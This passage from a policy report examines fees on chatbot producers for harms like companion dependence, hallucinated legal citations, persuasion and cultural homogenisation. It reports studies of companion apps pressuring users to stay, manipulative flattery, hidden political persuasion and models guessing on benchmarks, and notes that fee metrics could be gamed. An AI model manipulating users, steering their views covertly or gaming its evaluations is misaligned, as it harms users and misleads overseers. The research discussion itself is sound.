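Some users benefit from the same qualities that worry regulators. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But in another study, daily texting with a human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot. The review also cites a survey in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika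 said it had helped keep them from killing themselves. A survey cannot show what would have happened without the app, but a fee that drove such a product off the market could do serious harm.

A randomised trial of Flourish in several institutions provides stronger evidence. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that loneliness fell faster over a semester among people with access to the app than in the control group, and that their positive feelings increased. But the benefits may fade. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots built to treat mental illness in which symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

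### Who bears the harm

Dependence is mostly an internality (a harm users do to themselves), but it also burdens families, health services and employers. It harms others too, such as a friend who never gets an apology because a chatbot took the user's side. The trials measured only users, so they cannot show how much of the harm falls on other people.

Critics of a fee can argue that adults should be free to choose a chatbot that is bad for them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion users, found high levels of compulsive use in a lonely group and in a group it called "Fulfilled Dependent Users", so some people may depend on a chatbot and still be content with their lives.

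Others may have no alternative to a chatbot. *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025), a blog post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, cites health-service data showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment. If a fee made companions more expensive or less warm, some of these people would lose a source of comfort.

People do not always choose freely. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, give the example of offering a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. The offer satisfies the immediate wish but undermines the considered wish to quit. Kirk and colleagues found that some people wanted a chatbot more while enjoying it less, which fits this description. So does an app that pressures people to stay after they have said goodbye.

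People also cannot resist influence that they don't notice. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply was manipulative. Participants often missed flattery and other subtle tactics, or took them for ordinary politeness. But some recognised the manipulation and liked it anyway. The sample was also very small.

Impaired choice is a strong argument against tactics that override a decision to leave, but a weaker one against warmth that an adult notices, enjoys and would choose again.

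The argument from choice is much weaker for children. JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and 28% did so almost daily. Adolescents are still developing impulse control, and the law already restricts what companies may sell them. But the participants in the trials of emotional dependence described here were adults, and JCOTS found little research on minors. The case for protecting minors is therefore based more on what psychologists know about adolescence than on measured effects of chatbots.

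### Costs that a fee could cover

A first fee could cover crisis care and treatment for dependence, because health services already record what they spend on patients. It should leave out loneliness, strained friendships and relatives' unpaid care, which are real burdens but produce no bill. Employers do pay for retraining, but they do so for many reasons, and no study has isolated the share due to chatbots.

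Knox and colleagues assess the harm of an AI companion by comparing it with a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is a better basis for a fee because producers would pay for harm they could have avoided, and would not owe money merely because lonely people use their products.

Crisis care is the easiest cost to count. A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have required chatbot operators to report deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies linked to their products within 15 days. With such reports, the regulator would have a list of cases but would not know which ones the chatbots caused, since some users would have reached a crisis anyway. To estimate how many of these crises were avoidable, the regulator could compare crisis rates among similar users of different chatbots.

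Chatbot design probably affects some of these harms. JCOTS cites a study of simulated emergencies involving adolescents in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots 22% of the time. A regulator could repeat such tests before anyone is hurt.

Treatment for dependence would be harder to count. Doctors would first need to agree on who qualifies. Otherwise, the bill would depend on how readily each clinic accepted patients.

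That cost cannot yet be calculated from the trials. On Kirk and colleagues' estimate, if a million people used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about 43,000 additional people would want it more while enjoying it less. If one in a hundred of them needed treatment costing £1,000, the total would be £430,000, or 43p for each of the million users. If one in ten needed it, the cost would be £4.30 a user. Nobody has measured the proportion who would need treatment, so a regulator setting a fee today would be guessing within a range at least that wide.

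## Assessing false information from chatbots

Some chatbot falsehoods are accidental, as when a lawyer asks for precedents and the chatbot invents one. Others are deliberate, as when a chatbot writes a fake news report at a user's request. Persuasion overlaps with both, because a chatbot can change someone's mind with true claims, false claims or a mixture. A regulator would have to measure all three separately, because they harm different people and a fee that suits one may not suit the others.

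### How often chatbots guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model can answer each question or decline.

The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as follows:

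hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

A model that fails 20 questions, answering ten wrongly and declining ten, has a rate of 50%.

Leading models' rates on the benchmark differ greatly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark's page lists Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so a regulator would have to specify which effort setting to test.

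A model with a low rate can still give many false answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly and guessed on more than half of the questions it could not answer. A model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed on a quarter of the rest would have a rate of 25%, but would answer 20% of all the questions wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the benchmark, 8%.

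The benchmark does not measure how often people receive false answers in ordinary use, whether they believe them or what happens next. Its questions are harder than most questions people ask. People also use finished products, which may look up documents before answering, but looking up documents does not eliminate errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that do this still had hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

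### Answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but major inaccuracies in 20%. Many of the other problems were missing or misleading sources, which make an answer harder to check without making it false. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so their journalists may have graded strictly. Developers have also released much better models since.

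NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in circulation. Some of its prompts are innocent questions, some assume the claim is true, and some ask the chatbot to help spread it. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and some of the extra answers were false.

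NewsGuard's overall figure combines harm to people who ask innocent questions and get false answers with harm to readers of the false articles that propagandists request. A regulator could measure requested falsehoods by how often a chatbot complies, but novelists, satirists and teachers make similar requests for good reasons, so a fee based on compliance would also apply to their work.

### Persuasion

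*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. A control group talked to a chatbot about something neutral. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses, moved them 8.3 points.

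The AI models lost their advantage when the researchers limited them to the debaters' typing speed and message length, which also cut their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This comparison uses group averages, so it does not prove that adding claims changes minds, but it suggests that accuracy gives a persuader little advantage. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

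The effects mostly faded, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political topic, which users of ordinary chatbots seldom do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in more realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned them to different versions for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Some users of the unmodified version had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

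Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. The researchers estimated that the open conversation shifted votes for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, and hidden persuasion by 1 point, which could have been chance. The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade, since it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and the subject never came up for 40% of its users.

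The trial may overstate the danger because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views, paid participants to use the chatbot, and added features that encouraged them to talk about the economy. It may also understate the danger because they told the chatbot to be subtle and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

A chatbot can persuade people without misinforming them, because some questions, such as whether a government should pay everyone an income, depend on values as well as facts. Persuasion can also do good. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

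*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of seven models in a study of 19,145 people, and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. If a regulator based developers' fees on such a ranking, it would penalise a model that persuades people with accurate evidence and spare one that makes false claims but persuades few people.

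### Who pays for a false citation

Court records make fabricated legal citations a good example of how the harm from a chatbot's error spreads. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited cases that did not exist, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions that involve material invented by AI. It included 1,455 decisions by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to the legal data company Vaquill. Of these, 1,492 were American, and most of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

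Vaquill counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) points out that the known cases are few compared with all litigation, and that courts may miss others. In *Seither & Cherry Quad v. Oakland Automation USA* (2025), the court said it had not checked every page of the filings.

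The user pays when a court catches a chatbot's mistake. Among the U.S. cases involving lawyers for which Charlotin's database gives a dollar figure, the median penalty is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, in a dispute over a family winery. The lawyers' briefs in that dispute cited 15 cases that did not exist, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

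**People misled indirectly** can lose far more than the chatbot's user. The judge in the winery case permanently dismissed the client's claims, although he thought she shared responsibility for the errors. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony and the court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A fine is minor compared with a murder conviction, and a client may not know that the lawyer used a chatbot.

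Those who must check chatbots' claims include opposing lawyers and judges. Most of the winery penalty, $94,704, went towards the other side's legal fees, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Mealey's' *Chatbots Are ‘Word Guessers,’ Judge Says In Sanctioning Attorneys $1,485* (2025) describes a smaller award in Michigan for time spent responding to fake quotations.

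Lawyers who miss an opponent's AI errors may be denied fees. Barago (2026) notes in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* that several courts have awarded fees to lawyers who spotted such errors. But in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, where 21 of 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, the court refused to award fees to opponents who had not noticed the fabrications, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025).

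Courts themselves do much of the work of checking filings for false information from chatbots. In the federal appeal *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer blamed online case summaries, so the court searched several databases and found no summaries that matched. It fined her $2,500. Judges complain that such work distracts them from the merits of cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

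These penalties fell on the people who filed the documents rather than on the chatbot developers. Courts have good reason for this, since a lawyer who signs a brief has a duty to check it, but it gives developers little financial reason to prevent further errors. Billing developers would also be difficult with current records, because the database names the AI tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyer cases.

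The recorded penalties are a poor guide to the total cost. Even if all 587 cases had cost as much as the winery case, the total would be about $65 million over nearly four years. Checking citations that turn out to be genuine probably costs more than that. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and takes ten minutes to check each citation would charge $1,000 to check a brief with 20 citations. But even before chatbots existed, lawyers had to read the cases they cited, and chatbots save them time elsewhere, so a regulator could fairly charge developers only for the extra checking.

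### Careless speech

Most false answers from chatbots never reach a court. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford use the term "careless speech" for the wider problem of plausible, confident output that contains errors, misleading references or biased information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Each error may be minor, but Wachter and her co-authors argue that together they could damage science, education and the shared knowledge on which democracies depend.

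Lawsuits are badly suited to false information from chatbots because the harm is diffuse, and a single wrong answer rarely injures anyone enough to justify suing. Wachter and her co-authors examined European law and found that duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or situations. They propose that developers have a legal duty to reduce careless speech, and that the public be involved in deciding how they do it.

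They explain why small errors could matter, but they did not measure the damage. Measuring it would require comparing what chatbots tell people with what those people would otherwise have read or heard. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. If a chatbot replaces a worse source, it may leave people better informed even though it sometimes makes things up. Because no one can yet put a price on lost public knowledge, a fee for careless speech would have to be based on a measure of chatbot behaviour.

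### Who decides what is false

A fee on false information requires someone to decide what is false. A government with that power could penalise claims that embarrass it, and even honest experts are sometimes wrong. Private assessors also face accusations of bias, and American conservatives have accused NewsGuard of rating news sites according to its own politics.

American law severely limits any fee on false information from chatbots. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech. Governments may still punish narrower categories of false speech, such as fraud and defamation.

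The Supreme Court has also restricted taxes on speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), it rejected a sales tax that exempted magazines on some subjects, because officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether it owed the tax. A fee that rose with the number of false political statements a chatbot made would face a similar objection.

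Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a liability suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge declined at an early stage of the case to rule that it does. If higher courts extend that protection, developers could challenge any fee that depends on what their chatbots write.

European law lets governments restrict more speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression if the law provides for them and they are necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as protecting health or other people's reputations. But Europe has no general ban on false statements either. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 protects the discussion of information even if people strongly suspect that it is untrue.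 The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and mostly does not determine which individual statements are allowed.

### Charging for guesses

A scheme could avoid many of these disputes by charging for how a chatbot behaves when it does not know the answer. Guessing appears to depend on design, since leading models' guessing rates range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage developers to build models that always try to answer. A fee that rose with error rates could discourage this.

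Under this approach, someone must still decide what is true, because a tester needs the right answer to mark a guess as wrong. But the regulator can choose questions with settled answers, such as whether a court decided a particular case. A developer could not plausibly call such questions a test of political opinion. An American court might still object that the fee depends on content, but the fee would not favour either side of a public debate.

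A regulator that stayed neutral by leaving out every disputed subject would miss some of the false claims that worry people most, including many about vaccines and elections. It could include some of these, such as false claims about the date of an election, but would have to exclude claims that depend on interpretation or on evidence that experts still contest.

A fee based only on the hallucination rate would also be easy to game. A chatbot that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and one made more cautious to lower its rate might withhold accurate medical information that the user needed. The net score does not reward this, because a model that declines everything scores zero while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. Developers could also train their models on the test questions. There is little sign of this so far, since 86 models scored almost the same on the benchmark's public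 questions as on its private ones, but developers would have a stronger reason to try if a fee depended on the result.

Hidden persuasion needs a different test, because a chatbot can steer its users without saying anything false. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors send chatbots the same prompts repeatedly and check whether the answers become more political. They could detect a change without deciding which side was right, though they would have to agree on what counts as political. Publishing the findings might deter a company even without a fee. In the trial, people who used the persuasive version found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

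## Assessing cultural and linguistic uniformity

A chatbot may give much the same answer each time it gets the same request, and chatbots from different companies may give similar answers. Both patterns differ from homogenisation, in which people's own writing, speech and thought become more alike. Repetitive chatbots do little social damage if people ignore their answers or develop them in different ways, but such chatbots make homogenisation more likely, and researchers can test them far more easily than they can test a population.

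### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The average similarity over all pairs indicates how alike the texts are.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Three people each describe a holiday, and the embeddings of their texts, scaled to a length of 1, are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The similarity of two texts is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The three pairs score 0.8, 0 and 0.6, an average of 0.47. If a chatbot's suggestions change the third person's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), the scores become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and the average rises to 0.79. The other two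 people's texts are then less distinctive, even though they haven't changed.

Average similarity can also reflect things other than meaning, such as text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With one embedding model, the average similarity was 0.904 when they kept the first ten words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. A regulator that ignored length could charge a developer for giving long answers.

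### How alike chatbots' answers are

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

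These figures are less striking given that any two answers to the same request tend to resemble each other. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request does not explain all of the similarity.

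Nobody knows how much of this uniformity is specific to chatbots, because neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that AI had written most of them. People also reuse metaphors, and have likened time to a river since antiquity.

The river metaphor also shows how a finding can be exaggerated when others cite it. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters in a plot of the models' metaphors for time, one around a river and one around a weaver. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) describe this as models giving "either of two answers". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the model answers from the original study, they found a river in 90.2%, weaving in 3.3%, and a long tail of other images.

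Design affects this concentration. In the critics' own tests of 15 newer models, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that had a clear main idea. Its share fell to about a third when they asked the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Developers could build this instruction into their products. However, the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and the labelling model could identify no main idea in many more answers. A fee that rewarded variety alone might therefore encourage muddled answers.

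### Effects on people's writing

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on homogenisation, in which 293 people in Britain wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for either one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable they were, and the least creative writers gained most.

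But the stories also became more alike. When writers had access to one AI idea, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the range among unaided stories. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories and found the effect with three embedding models. A common statistical correction reversed the effect, but they traced the reversal to the correction itself.

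The experiment is good evidence that AI ideas can narrow a group's output, but the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary use. Every idea for a given topic came from the same model and fixed prompt, and writers who choose their own chatbots and prompts might diverge more. Using different chatbots may not help much, though. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which people's writing converged in style even when they used models from different companies. Such convergence would also make it hard to identify one producer as responsible.

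A chatbot can also make one group's writing style more like another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to draft an email asking for leave. Some participants were randomly assigned to receive GPT-4o suggestions as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. A program trained to identify the writer's nationality was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails, which had no festivals or dishes to reveal the writer's nationality, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

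When using AI, Indian writers moved towards American style more than American writers moved towards Indian style. One Indian writer without AI described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while another with AI wrote of family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". However, the range of words within each Indian text grew to match the American level. Individual texts can therefore become more varied while the differences between groups shrink.

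These results are less certain than the paper's statistics imply. The main test treated nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although the same 118 people wrote all of them.

Studies of published writing also suggest growing uniformity. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content intact. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), traces of writers' native languages in scientific abstracts have weakened since language models arrived. They weakened further when the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts. The paper treats this result as an upper bound because few scientists use AI so heavily.

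Online discussion is a counterexample to the claim that conversational AI makes writing more uniform. An earlier study by Liu suggested that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared. When Liu and Shu reanalysed 6.06 million comments, they found that changes in comment length explained most of this pattern, which disappeared when they compared comments of similar length. In 575,000 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, they also found no sign of increasing uniformity on technical sites, where people were most likely to turn to ChatGPT instead.

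### Effects on speech

A writer can paste in a chatbot's words without absorbing them. To rule this out, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They have since extended their data to April 2026. They transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes and tracked words that ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve". To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined other words whose use had previously followed the same pattern.

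Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common on science and technology podcasts than this estimate. Its use later fell to 15% below the estimate, after people came to see it as a sign of AI and OpenAI's newer models used it less often. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than estimated.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed the pattern.

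This is strong evidence that chatbots change how people speak, but not that they make speech less varied. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer on the podcasts, so speakers may have picked up "meticulous" without dropping other words.

### Individual gain and collective loss

People have good reasons to accept a chatbot's suggestions. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI cut task time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Doshi and Hauser liken the result to a social dilemma, because if readers prefer stories that draw on AI ideas, each writer has a reason to use them even as the stories grow more alike.

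Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, turn this dilemma into a mathematical model. Each writer chooses a level of conformity between 0, which means keeping a personal style, and 1, which means adopting the chatbot's. The choice depends on *b*, the reward for clear and familiar prose; *c*, the cost of abandoning one's own style; and *θ*, the value of standing out from other writers. If these values are the same for everyone, and *b* is more than twice *θ*, then:

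each writer's choice = (*b* − *θ*) ÷ (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

best level for the group = (*b* − 2*θ*) ÷ (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*)

*θ* counts twice in the group's formula because a distinctive writer also helps everyone else to stand out. If *b* is 3 and *c* and *θ* are both 1, writers move two-thirds of the way to the chatbot's style, although half would be best for the group. On the model's measure, variety would be 2.25 times as great if they moved only halfway. A writer who refuses to use the chatbot is still worse off, because everyone else's styles have moved closer together.

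Homogenisation is the purest externality of the three harms, because a writer who conforms may be better off while others lose. But some writers who conform lose something they value themselves. An Indian writer, for example, might have preferred to describe Diwali in more detail.

In the model, there is nothing to charge for if nobody values distinctiveness. In that case *θ* is zero, both formulas give three-quarters, and the common style is a useful standard. Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate *θ* from data, which a regulator would need to do to set a fee.

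### The problem of pricing culture

Variety in writing has no market price. Economists sometimes value such things, an unspoilt view for example, by asking people what they would pay to keep them. If 50 million adults would each pay £2 a year to preserve variety in writing, its loss would be valued at £100 million a year. At £20 each, the figure would be £1 billion. Few people have considered the question, so their answers would depend heavily on how the survey described the loss.

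A regulator would also need a baseline. Comparing today's writing with writing from before ChatGPT would not isolate the effect of chatbots, because language was already changing. On the Reddit forums that Liu and Shu studied, left-wing and right-wing users' comments converged between 2019 and 2022 but stopped converging before ChatGPT's release. A regulator who simply compared today's comments with those from 2019 would wrongly attribute that convergence to chatbots. The regulator could instead compare people who use chatbots with people who do not, but the two groups differ in other ways, and people who avoid chatbots may still pick up words from those who use them.

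Even with a baseline, someone would have to decide which kinds of variety count, because accents, metaphors, plots and political opinions do not all change together. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no official standard for evaluating social impacts, and that cultural values cover "an infinite list of topics". A government that chose from that list would be deciding which parts of a culture deserve protection.

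### Whether a common style is a loss

In 1490 William Caxton, England's first printer, complained that he did not know whether to write "egges" or "eyren", because the word varied by region. Printing helped to settle many such questions. Readers gained a written language they could understand across the country. Regional forms lost standing, but few people today would want printers to have paid for that loss.

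Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting because, in both cases, a few sources reach many people, who may pass on what they hear to others the sources didn't reach. But unlike a broadcast, a chatbot can adapt what it says to each user. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, variety among writers was about three times as great when each writer's model learned only from that writer as when all the models learned from the whole population.

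A common style can also widen access. Chatbots help non-native speakers write formal English, and scientists may get a fairer reading when their abstracts no longer reveal their first language. Yakura and colleagues warn that the benefit may come with a new stigma if readers come to associate words such as "delve" with low skill or careless use of AI. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, a research review, concludes that technology is not inherently good or bad for creativity, and that much depends on the task and on how people use the tool. For example, a novelist who asks a chatbot for twenty unusual plots and rejects them all may write a stranger book than one who works alone.

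### What a fee could fund

A government could still charge developers and spend the money on languages that chatbots serve badly. It could pay for recordings of speakers, translations, dictionaries, or new books and films.

This spending would be hard to call compensation, because nobody can identify who lost out or how much they lost. It would also be a poor form of repair. The Indians in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were writing in English, and a Marathi dictionary would not restore their ways of writing it. Developers might even benefit, since new recordings and texts are useful training data. A better Marathi chatbot would help Marathi speakers, but it could also draw their writing towards a single style.

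The spending would be a cultural subsidy. France taxes cinema tickets to support film-making without first calculating how much damage foreign films do to French culture. A legislature could set a chatbot levy in the same way, by deciding how much it wants to spend on minority languages and who should contribute. It would not have to invent a price for lost variety, but it could no longer claim that each developer was paying for harm it had caused. The levy would also give developers no reason to make their chatbots' answers more varied.

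## Deciding who counts as the producer

A chatbot fee could fall on any of several companies. One company trains the model, another adapts it, a third sells it as a companion with a name and a face, and an app store takes a share of the subscription. Packaging raises a similar problem in waste law, because it can pass through several companies and countries before a customer throws it away.

### How waste law chooses one firm

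The European Union's packaging regulation, which has applied since 12 August 2026, defines a producer as "any manufacturer, importer or distributor" that is the first to supply packaging or packaged goods in a member state.

The European Commission's *Guidance document for Regulation (EU) 2025/40 on packaging and packaging waste* (2026) illustrates this with a company that packs fruit. If the company sells the fruit to a supermarket in its own country, the company is the producer. If it sells to a supermarket in another member state, the supermarket is the producer, because it is the first to offer the fruit there. But if the company sells online to a shopper in that other country, it must pay the fee there itself.

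The regulation places a separate duty on the "manufacturer", which must make sure that packaging meets the design and labelling rules. This is usually the company whose brand is on the package, even if another company made the package, because the Commission assumes that the brand owner decides the design. One firm can therefore be responsible for a package's design while another pays for the waste. A chatbot law could likewise assign design duties to the developer and require the company that sells the product to pay.

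Online marketplaces can also have duties. Under the EU regulation, a marketplace can agree to pay fees on a seller's behalf. British law makes the marketplace responsible for packaging that overseas businesses sell through it.

### Small firms, free riders and orphans

In Britain, a company pays packaging disposal fees only if it has a turnover of at least £2 million and supplies more than 50 tonnes of packaging a year. At £192 a tonne, crossing the 50-tonne limit raises a company's bill from nothing to about £9,600, which gives companies near the limit a reason to stay small or split in two. The EU regulation requires producers of any size to register, though those that supply less than 10 tonnes a year can file a simpler report.

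A company that sells directly to customers in another EU country must also appoint an authorised representative there to carry out its legal duties. On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to suspend this requirement until 2032 for EU companies that supply less than a tonne a year to the country concerned, according to The Brussels Times' *EU suspends packaging producer rules for small players until 2032* (2026). National authorities could still demand a representative from a company that had broken the rules or split itself up to qualify for the suspension. The governments and Parliament have yet to approve the deal.

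A coalition of trade associations had supported a suspension to make compliance more workable, according to EUROPEN's *Industry Coalition Supports Temporary Suspension of National Authorised Representative Requirement Under EPR* (2026). Bulgaria objected in comments to the Council of the EU, calling the representative "a key practical tool" for enforcement, especially in online trade. The same disagreement would probably arise over chatbots, which almost any company can offer across borders.

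To catch free riders, the packaging regulation places duties on businesses that sellers depend on. Online platforms must obtain a seller's registration number and a declaration of compliance before letting the seller trade. Companies that store and ship goods for sellers must also check this information and suspend sellers that do not correct errors in it. To cover orphan products, producers or their PROs must provide a guarantee that covers waste costs if they become insolvent or close. A country can use a public fund, financed by producers' fees, for the same purpose.

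### The chain behind a chatbot

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI supply chain that starts with companies that provide computing power and data. A developer uses these to train a base model. Another firm may fine-tune it, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. A deployer then builds a product around the model, and an app store may distribute that product and collect payment.

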